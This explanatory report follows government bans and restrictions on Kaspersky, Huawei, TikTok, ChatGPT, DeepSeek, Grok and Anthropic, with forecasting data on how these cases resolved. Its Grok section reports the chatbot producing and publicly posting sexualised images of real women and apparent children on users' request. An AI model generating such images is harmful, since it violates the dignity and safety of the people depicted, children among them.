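On 15 May 2019 the Commerce Department announced that it would put Huawei on the Entity List. The list names companies and people that officials have reasonable cause to believe are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy. Americans need a licence to supply them with goods, software or technology subject to US export rules. The listing therefore restricts what Huawei can buy from American suppliers, whereas the later Kaspersky ban restricts what Kaspersky can sell to American customers.

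The listing took effect the next day and covered Huawei and 68 affiliates abroad, which officials feared Huawei would otherwise use to get around it (International Trade Insights, 2019). Commerce would review licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Thompson Hine's *Huawei Technologies Co., Ltd. and 68 Affiliates Added to BIS Entity List* (2019). Later that year the Bureau of Industry and Security added 46 more affiliates, bringing the number of listed entities to 115.

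Within days, however, Commerce issued a temporary general licence that let American companies keep supporting existing Huawei networks and phones. Rural American telephone companies ran Huawei equipment and needed parts and software fixes. The licence first ran for 90 days, and Commerce kept extending it until it lapsed on 13 August 2020, almost fifteen months after the listing. So at the end of 2019, American companies were still dealing with Huawei even though it was on the list.

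The voting rules help explain why Commerce softened the listing instead of withdrawing it. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A new exemption is therefore usually more likely than a removal.

### Foreign-made chips and the British reversal

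Huawei could still buy chips from factories outside the United States. In May 2020 a Commerce Department rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020) began requiring a US license for certain items made abroad with American technology or software, if the maker knew they were going to Huawei. The rule first covered chips that Huawei had designed itself, which it ordered mainly from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In August 2020 Commerce extended it to chips designed by anyone. Since nearly every advanced chip factory used American tools, Huawei lost its supply of leading-edge chips.

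This changed policy in Britain within two months. In January 2020 the government had decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G mobile networks. On 14 July it reversed that decision and said operators would have to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment at the end of the year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had advised that Huawei would have to use substitute chips, and that the centre could not vouch for products built with them.

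The British government was also under pressure from Washington and from its own members of parliament, so the technical reason may not have been the only one. Still, the order of events is unusually clear. The American control on parts came first, and it changed the British assessment of Huawei's equipment. The British government did not issue binding legal directions to operators until October 2022, more than two years after the announcement.

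### How long each step took

| | Kaspersky | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Early official warning | 2004 (military intelligence reports) | October 2012 (House committee report) |
| First government-wide binding act | September 2017 | August 2018 |
| Time from warning to act | about 13 years | 5 years 10 months |
| Near-total ban | September 2024 (sales and updates) | August 2020 (chips, and no general licence) |
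| Time from act to near-total ban | 7 years | 2 years |

The length of each wait depends heavily on the start date. The wait for Kaspersky falls to about five years, close to Huawei's, if counted from the Pentagon's 2012 assessment. Huawei's rises to about ten if counted from the failed 3Com bid. The end date for Huawei is also debatable, because the 2020 rules cut off its supplies but did not stop Americans from buying its products. The FCC stopped approving new Huawei equipment for sale in November 2022, four years and three months after the purchasing ban.

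The Kaspersky and Huawei cases overstate how likely a supplier is to be banned after a warning, because they were chosen for ending in bans. Their waits of five or six years might suggest a chance of nearly 20% a year, which would be far too high for suppliers in general. In 2021 a Justice Department official said the department was examining dozens of Russian companies. Almost three years later, Kaspersky was the only company that Commerce had banned under the 2019 powers.

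In both cases the purchasing ban grew partly because it left obvious gaps, and officials could point to each gap as a reason for the next measure. Removing Kaspersky from a vendor list left installed copies in place, removing branded products left its code embedded in other products, and clearing federal computers left the software on private ones. Some steps also needed legal powers that did not exist at the start, but a government that has created a power for one supplier can use it on another with much less effort. President Trump signed the executive order behind the Kaspersky sales ban on the day Commerce announced the Huawei listing, when Chinese telecoms equipment was the main concern. The FCC list began in March 2021 with five Chinese companies, including Huawei, and Kaspersky became the first Russian entry a year later, according to Silicon UK's *Russia's Kaspersky, China Telecom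 Added To US National Security List*.

The timing of the steps against the two companies does not match the timing of new evidence very well. The Israeli discovery was probably the most important factor in the 2017 directive, but the intrusion dated from 2014. Russia had since interfered in the 2016 US election, and the Director of National Intelligence cited that interference to Congress while it was considering Kaspersky. The FCC listed Kaspersky in March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the sales ban grew out of a case that the White House revived because of the invasion. The stated reason for listing Huawei in May 2019 was an indictment, unsealed that January, for violating US sanctions on Iran. The announcement also came days after trade talks with China broke down, and in June President Trump offered to ease the restrictions as part of a truce. Commerce's chip rules had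 the narrower purpose of stopping Huawei from getting around the listing.

### Supplier nationality or product evidence

One reading is that these bans followed mostly from where the suppliers were based, not from any particular fault in their products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 determination against Kaspersky supports this reading. Its first ground is that the company falls under Russian jurisdiction and must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service, which Kaspersky did not dispute. The bureau also wrote that the risk did not depend on how well the software caught viruses. Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations, but the bureau refused because the ties to Russia would remain.

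The Huawei case looks similar. In 2012 the House committee focused on what the Chinese state could do, and the US government never published an example of Huawei equipment spying on an American network. British engineers who had examined the company's code for years reported serious flaws in 2019, but the National Cyber Security Centre attributed them to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference.

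But nationality cannot fully explain the bans. If the Times report is right, the theft from the NSA employee's computer involved Kaspersky's product, and officials may also have seen classified evidence. The type of product mattered too. Antivirus software runs at the core of the operating system, and network equipment carries everyone's traffic, so a hostile government could do more with them than with most imports. Kaspersky argued that Congress had singled it out, since many other technology companies operated in Russia. The D.C. Circuit replied that the experts had warned about Kaspersky and not about those companies. Both Entity List decisions also cited conduct. The Huawei decision cited alleged sanctions violations. The other, issued on the day of the Kaspersky sales ban, cited three Kaspersky companies' cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities, but the announcement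 gave no example.

A company's nationality also does little to predict when a government will act against it. Kaspersky was a Russian company throughout the two decades before 2024, and Russian law already required it to help the intelligence services when the US government first ordered its software removed in 2017. A forecaster who knew only these facts would have had reason to expect a ban eventually, but no reason to expect one in 2017 or 2024 rather than in any other year.

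## The TikTok ban and the forecasts made about it

Unlike the restrictions on Kaspersky and Huawei, which tightened over the years, the TikTok ban took effect on schedule but did not stop some 170 million Americans from using the app. Congress had outlawed the video app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it, and the Supreme Court had upheld the law. Thousands of people forecast these steps, often on similar-sounding questions that resolved in opposite ways.

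### The failed ban of 2020

President Trump first tried to ban TikTok on 6 August 2020 with the executive order *Addressing the Threat Posed by TikTok* (2020). It prohibited transactions with ByteDance after 45 days, under a 1977 law that gives presidents economic powers in an emergency. In a letter to Congress, the White House said TikTok's data could help China track federal employees and collect material for blackmail. On 14 August, Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

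Commerce turned the first order into a list of five prohibited kinds of transaction. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a Trump appointee, blocked the ban on new downloads on 27 September, the day it was due to start. The other prohibitions were due to take effect on 12 November. Three TikTok users sued in Pennsylvania, and Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked those prohibitions on 30 October in *Marland v. Trump*. Nichols did the same in December.

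The 1977 law does not let a president regulate the exchange of "informational materials", even indirectly. According to ASIL Insights (2021), Beetlestone found that the prohibitions would stop Americans from exchanging such material on the app. The rulings therefore concerned the limits of that law and left open whether Congress could ban TikTok. In February 2021 the Biden administration asked the courts to pause the litigation, and that June it replaced Trump's first order with general criteria for reviewing foreign apps, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order to sell remained in place, but nobody enforced it.

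### The law of 2024

Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022, but a broader bill stalled the next year. Montana passed its own ban in 2023, and a federal judge blocked it. The effort in Congress revived after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, when lawmakers of both parties accused TikTok of promoting pro-Palestinian videos. But as late as April 2024, lawmakers had given no public evidence that the Chinese government had used the app against Americans, according to OPB's *TikTok ban expected to become law, but it’s not so simple* (2024).

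On 13 March 2024 the House passed a divest-or-ban bill with 352 votes in favour (Bomboy 2024, *A national TikTok ban and the First Amendment*). House leaders then attached a revised version to an aid package for Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan that the Senate would find hard to reject. The Senate passed the package on 23 April and President Biden signed it the next day. ByteDance had 270 days to sell TikTok, until 19 January 2025, the day before the next inauguration. After that, app stores and hosting companies that served TikTok would risk fines of $5,000 per user. The president could grant one 90-day extension if a sale was in progress.

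TikTok sued, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the law 3–0 in December 2024, rejecting the same bill-of-attainder argument that had failed for Kaspersky in 2018. Fortune (2025) reported that the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, holding that the security risk outweighed the limit on speech.

### A few hours offline and a year without enforcement

Biden had already said he would leave enforcement to Trump. TikTok wanted a firmer promise for the companies that carried it, did not get one, and shut down its US service on the evening of 18 January, shortly before the law took effect. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. The next morning Trump promised an order that would shield those companies from liability, and the app was working again within hours, though new downloads did not resume until February.

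On 20 January, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He signed four more orders, in April, June and twice in September. None of them used the 90-day extension in the statute. By the third order, the Associated Press described the delays as "without clear legal basis" in a headline listed in Forrester's *Trump Extends TikTok Ban Deadline For A Third Time*.

TikTok avoided a ban in January 2026, when a joint venture took over its American business. American and other investors took 80.1% of the venture, including 15% each for Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Avoids US Ban as Joint Venture Deal Officially Closes* (2026). ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled.

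### Whether party predicted the action

Trump and Biden both reversed their positions on TikTok between 2020 and 2025. Trump, a Republican, tried to ban the app, and Biden, a Democrat, dropped the attempt but later signed a ban, which Trump then suspended. Anyone forecasting from party, or from Trump's own record, would have expected strict enforcement from 20 January 2025. Party was also a poor guide in Congress. Most House members of both parties voted for the bill, and some Republican senators warned companies in January 2025 that they still faced huge liabilities, whatever Trump promised.

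Trump's more recent statements were a much better guide. He came out against the bill in March 2024, arguing that a ban would help Facebook, and his campaign joined TikTok that June. When Biden signed the law, GZERO Media was already calling Trump's return to office TikTok's best hope. In December Trump asked the Supreme Court to pause the law so that he could negotiate, as Lawfare described. By then his position had been public and steady for nine months. But his August 2020 statements would have misled anyone forecasting 2025, so such statements are very useful for forecasting one year ahead and of little use five years ahead.

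### What the forecasts gave

Forecasters did fairly well at predicting how the courts would rule. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd answering *Will a US federal court issue declaratory and/or injunctive relief* (2024) at one point gave a 27% chance that a court would block the law by 20 January 2025. In mid-December 2024, traders on Manifold's *If the TikTok "ban" bill passes, will its enforcement be blocked* put the chance at 21%. The Verge's *TikTok still seems headed for a ban after its Supreme Court arguments* reported that an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence gave TikTok a 30% chance of winning at the Supreme Court and lowered the figure after the oral argument.

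The description of the Manifold question included an "outside view" that courts had blocked one out of one previous attempts. OPB's count, with Montana, would have made it three out of three. These base rates were misleading because the earlier judges had ruled on emergency powers and on a state law. Acts of Congress against a named foreign supplier were a closer comparison, and courts had upheld both the Kaspersky and Huawei acts, so the traders were right to put the chance of a block well below the simple count.

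The forecasts were less accurate about what would follow the ruling. Just after the Supreme Court decision, Polymarket gave a 79% chance and Kalshi an 89% chance that TikTok would be banned by the end of April, according to Patrick's *Prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi expect 79-89% chance of US TikTok ban*. At about the same time, a market listed on Manifold's *How Many Supreme Court Justices will hold in favor of TikTok* gave only a 49% chance that the app would be "meaningfully banned" on 1 March. In December 2024, 22 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will TikTok still be available in the United States* had given an 81.6% chance that it would be available on 31 December 2025 and still under a foreign adversary's ownership, a 5.1% chance that it would be available under a new owner, and a 13.3% chance that it would be unavailable.

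| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Courts block enforcement (Manifold) | 21% | No | 0.04 |
| December 2024 | Available and still foreign-owned at end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 82% | Yes | 0.03 |
| January 2025 | Banned before May 2025 (Polymarket, in Patrick) | 79% | Resolved yes, disputed | 0.04 |
| January 2025 | Meaningfully banned on 1 March 2025 (Manifold) | 49% | No | 0.24 |
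| November 2025 | Available and still foreign-owned at end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |

The Metaculus forecast became less accurate as the deadline approached. By November 2025 the forecast chance of a new owner had risen to 39%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would "consummate that transaction" when they met on 30 October (Fortune, 2025). The forecasters probably mistook the announcement of the deal for its closing, which came three weeks after the deadline.

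These are five forecasts about one app, so the scores aren't enough to rank the platforms. The third score also depends on a vote about the meaning of a word.

### "Banned", "unavailable" and "sold"

*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), a study of Polymarket, points out that the resolution criteria and any later clarifications, not the title, govern a market. To count in the main Polymarket question on TikTok, a ban under federal law on downloading or using the app had to have "gone into effect" for most Americans by 30 April 2025, according to Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades.

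When TikTok went dark, the question resolved yes, with almost $120 million traded on it. Losing bettors objected that TikTok had shut itself down without any enforcement. Holders of tokens in a system called UMA settle Polymarket's disputes by secret vote, and voters in the minority pay a penalty. According to DL News' *Polymarket bettors rebel over prediction market’s call on TikTok closure in US*, the voters answered that the law had taken effect and that enforcement was irrelevant. Their reading fits the written rule better. If they had voted the other way, the 79% forecast would have scored 0.62 instead of 0.04.

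Polymarket then rewrote the question so that the ban had to become "legally enforceable" between 22 January and 30 April. If Trump's order had lapsed for even a day without a sale, that would have been enough, even if officials did nothing. Trump signed the extension on 4 April, the day before the first order was due to run out. The final trades on this version, which Struct also lists, put 99.9% on no. Another Polymarket question used the old wording and asked about a ban at any time in 2025. Its last trades put 99.9% on yes.

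Forecasting questions about TikTok split in a similar way in 2024. By October 2024, months before any ban took effect, Metaculus' *Will the United States government either ban TikTok or force a sale* had resolved yes for the period before 2025. Polymarket's question on whether TikTok would be banned in 2024 resolved no, according to Accrue's *TikTok banned in the US in 2024?*. The Metaculus result makes sense if passing the law counts as forcing a sale. Kalshi's *TIKTOKBAN* terms excluded that reading in advance. A forced sale did not count and the prohibition had to take effect by the deadline, so the terms gave Trump's 2020 order as an example that would have failed.

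The meaning of "sold" was no clearer. A Polymarket question on whether a sale would be announced in 2025 resolved yes because a public statement that ByteDance intended to sell was enough, according to Accrue's *TikTok sale announced by...?*. But Manifold's *At EOY 2025, will ByteDance own the American version of TikTok?* also resolved yes. A commenter there had asked what would happen if ByteDance kept a percentage of the new company, as it ended up doing.

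### Separate probabilities for each step

TikTok would become permanently unavailable in the United States only if Congress passed the law, ByteDance failed to sell by the deadline, the courts upheld the law and the president enforced it. A single probability for "a ban" combines all four conditions. By mid-December 2024 the law had passed and no sale was near, so the main uncertainties were whether the courts would uphold the law and whether the president would enforce it.

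The forecasts from that month allow a rough separation. If the chance of courts blocking the law was 21%, the chance that they would let it stand was 79%. Traders gave 42% to a ban by the end of 2025 in Manifold's *Will TikTok be banned in the US by the end of 2025?*. Dividing gives

0.42 / 0.79 ≈ 0.53,

so they implied about a 53% chance of a ban once the courts had upheld the law. The Metaculus figure of 13.3% for an app that was unavailable at the end of the year gives about 17% by the same division. The numbers come from different crowds, but the gap is large and has a plausible explanation. A ban could take effect in January and be a dead letter by December, and presidential discretion decided which of the two a forecaster was really being asked about.

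No court forced Trump to enforce the law. Some traders had thought he had little discretion, and one commenter on the Manifold question expected that if he didn't enforce it, somebody would sue and a federal court would make him. But a plaintiff must usually show a concrete injury of their own, and the rivals that stood to gain most from a ban had little wish to sue the president. Forrester's *A TikTok Ban Is More Likely, But It Might Not Go Dark* had pointed out before the inauguration that Trump could tell the Justice Department not to act.

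Narrow questions separated these steps better. In January 2025 Polymarket had markets on whether the Supreme Court would delay the law, whether Apple would remove the app by 20 January, and whether Trump would take executive action to delay enforcement by 27 January. All three were settled within days. The Court did not delay the law, Apple removed the app, and Trump took executive action to delay enforcement. A trader could have forecast each outcome correctly while people still argued over whether TikTok had been "banned".

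Forecasters also had to estimate separately what would happen at each later deadline. Enforcement was due to resume on 5 April, 19 June, 17 September and 16 December 2025, but each time Trump had already signed another delay. Days before the first of these dates, Forrester's *TikTok Won't Get Banned This Week* predicted a deal or another extension. Another delay carried little risk for Trump because no court had stopped the previous one, whereas letting the delay expire would have cut off an app he had promised to save.

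## Regulators that blocked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Regulators outside the United States have blocked AI chatbots within days of a scandal by using existing general laws, whereas the American fight over TikTok lasted years. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026. The officials relied on privacy law or rules against obscene material, and none cited catastrophic risk.

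### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said users might also have seen other subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. On 30 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

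The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante's president signed the order alone because it was urgent, and the full board ratified it on 8 April.

The Garante opened its inquiry because of press reports about the leak, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on them, produced false information about individuals and did not check users' ages. All of this had been true since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so the leak explains the date of the order better than its content. Liguori and Foco (2023), two Italian lawyers, also mention the heavy media coverage of ChatGPT in the preceding months. The Garante was also unusually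 ready to act, having blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023.

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and the two sides held a video conference two days later. On 11 April the Garante set out nine conditions in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the block would lift as soon as it did:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data;
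- let people in Italy object to that use, whether or not they had an account;
- let them have false information about themselves corrected or, failing that, deleted;
- link to the notice where users sign up;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training;
- let users object to training on their conversations;
- ask users' ages and turn away minors on the basis of their answers.

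The other two conditions, a plan for real age verification and a public information campaign, had later deadlines.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven requirements. ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service came back the same day. The block had lasted 29 days. OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false information, and in the meantime it offered people a form and an email address.

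The two remaining conditions caused a longer dispute. OpenAI ran newspaper advertisements without first getting the Garante's agreement on their content, and the Garante objected strongly. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

A Rome court suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it a year later. According to Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante no longer had the power to issue the fine. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company established in an EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary on 15 February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the Garante should have handed its file to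 the Irish authority. The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

For forecasters, the move to Dublin matters more than the money because the Irish regulator has tended to negotiate. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. That August it went to court to stop the social network X from training Grok on users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). National authorities can still take provisional measures in an emergency, for up to three months, but Italy would now find it harder than in 2023 to justify another sudden block on a company with an Irish base.

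### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within days millions of people had downloaded its free chatbot. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025).

DeepSeek replied to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, within a day. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. Registered users could still log in through the website, and in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) the authority treated this as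 proof that DeepSeek served people in Italy and was therefore subject to EU law. It also found that the privacy policy was only in English, that the company stored data in China without the required safeguards, and that it had not appointed a representative in the EU.

The Garante used the same legal power as in the ChatGPT order, but this time it called the ban "definitive" although its investigation had only just opened. It acted 18 days before its own deadline, so a forecaster who took that deadline as the earliest date for a block would have been wrong.

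OpenAI had offered to cooperate within four days of the order against it, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, which left little to negotiate. The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban on DeepSeek as continuing in March 2026, more than 13 months after it began. The ban covers only the service that DeepSeek runs itself. The company had published R1's weights, so Italians could still run the model on their own machines or through another provider.

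South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission acted more slowly. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February and admitted it had neglected Korean law. The commission found that user data had gone to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek agreed, and the app left the Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

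South Korea paused DeepSeek downloads in 2025 through an informal request rather than an order, although headlines often called it a ban. The pause applied only to new downloads, so existing users could keep using the app. DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the country in late January, according to an industry estimate in Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

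The commission adopted its findings on 23 April, and the app returned on 28 April, 72 days after its removal. DeepSeek had published a Korean privacy policy and let users refuse to have their data sent abroad or used for training. The commission had also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent to ByteDance's subsidiary, but officials could not yet confirm the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. As in Italy in 2023, the service returned on the basis of promises and partial fixes, before the regulator had closed its case.

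In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner tried another route by reporting the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove it.

### Bans on government devices

Many more governments barred DeepSeek from their own computers, the kind of purchasing exclusion that began the Kaspersky and Huawei cases. Texas did so on 31 January 2025 and New York on 10 February, according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia, Iowa and others followed, and some states also banned other Chinese products, such as the AI agent Manus and the social network RedNote, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*. The Australian government told its agencies on 4 February to remove DeepSeek and gave the same instruction about Kaspersky 17 days later, according to the Australian Government's *Protective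 Security Directions under PSPF*.

The US federal government took longer to restrict DeepSeek. Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act barred the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A Department of Homeland Security order then extended the exclusion to civilian agencies. The stated reason was that federal employees using DeepSeek might send sensitive data to China, according to Reuters' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026).

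The department issued that order in late July 2026 but did not make it public until 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Anyone judging in September whether the United States had barred DeepSeek from federal agencies would have wrongly answered no. The exclusion still came about 18 months after R1's release, a much shorter gap than the one between the first congressional report on Huawei and that company's exclusion.

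### Grok in January 2026

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit any photograph posted on the network. Users began telling Grok to undress the people in the photographs, mostly women and in some cases children, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

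The story spread worldwide around 2 January 2026. On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Its communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia followed a day later under its Communications and Multimedia Act, which makes it an offence to transmit obscene material. The Malaysian regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI and considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines blocked Grok too, for about a week.

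On 9 January, X limited image editing on the network to paying subscribers, but its critics were not satisfied. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, after 22 days, on condition that X kept its commitments.

British and EU regulators opened investigations but did not block Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to have a service blocked. It kept the case open after X changed Grok, but in February it said it could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app because of the way the Act treats chatbots.

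The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. On 26 January it opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to determine whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its network. By then X had withdrawn the function that caused the outcry, which removed the most obvious reason for an emergency measure.

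Such proceedings are slow. The Commission opened an earlier case against X under the same law in December 2023 and issued its first fine in December 2025. The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks were the wrong precedent for predicting that the Grok investigations would lead to a block within weeks, because officials in those two countries could order one without finishing an investigation.

### Speed and grounds

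| Case | Trigger | Legal basis | Days from trigger to action | Days to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | 10 | 29 |
| DeepSeek, Italy | R1 release and surge in users, from 20 January 2025 | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | 10 | Still banned in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Same | Recommendation under the privacy act | 26 | 72 |
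| Grok, Indonesia | Reports of sexualised images, about 2 January 2026 | 2020 rules on prohibited online content | 8 | 22 |
| Grok, Malaysia | Same | Communications and Multimedia Act | 9 | 12 |

The trigger dates for DeepSeek and Grok are judgments, because interest in both grew over several days. If the count starts at the Garante's first question instead, Italy took two days to block DeepSeek.

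These quick reactions come from the countries that acted. Data protection authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states also investigated ChatGPT in 2023 under the same regulation as Italy, but none of them blocked it. By March 2026, no European authority other than Italy's had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. So for any one EU country, the leak was a poor predictor of a block. The chance that at least one of them would act was much higher and depended heavily on the Garante.

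The grounds for these blocks also limit what they can predict about frontier models. The Garante was concerned with privacy, not with whether R1 could help somebody build a weapon, and the Indonesian and Malaysian officials were concerned with images of undressed women and children. A more capable model doesn't give a privacy regulator more reason to act unless it also collects more data or reaches more children. The blocked products all had a large public audience and a fault that journalists could show with a screenshot or a privacy policy.

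### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to act against general-purpose AI models themselves. These are models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". In practice such a request would be a model-specific order, because a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

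The Act also covers dangers that privacy law leaves out. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety or security across the EU. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act's explanatory recitals include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to consider.

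The Commission would normally take several steps before a withdrawal. It can first demand documents. If these don't settle the matter, its AI Office can test the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. A formal alert from a panel of independent scientists can also prompt a test. The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

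Little of this process is compulsory. The dialogue is optional, and only the clause on reducing a serious risk expressly depends on the AI Office having tested the model. The Act requires only that a restriction, withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably also expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not have worked, since EU measures must be proportionate. The main fixed step is giving the provider at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases. An ordinary withdrawal would therefore take at least two weeks, compared with two days for Italy's ban on DeepSeek.

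Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations, so for now regulators are more likely to act against newer models.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall any model. Four months is a short time for a procedure that would normally start with requests for documents. A withdrawal would be hard to hide because users would lose access, but a dialogue or a request to reduce a risk could stay private.

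## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had refused to lift two limits on military use of its Claude models, and within a week it lost the right to supply the US military. Regulators had blocked ChatGPT and Grok after a leak or scandal, but neither preceded this designation.

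### From contract terms to a sanction

U.S. defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The military's terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

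In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on the use of Americans' data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary of war negotiating for the Pentagon, that he thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with such data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

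On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Anthropic's limits on use, which had been acceptable for two years, now conflicted with a general policy. Newspapers covered the dispute over the following weeks, and Amodei argued his side in a long essay and an interview with the New York Times.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the limits. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Making both threats later counted against the government in court, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was indispensable.

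Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency on Truth Social to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

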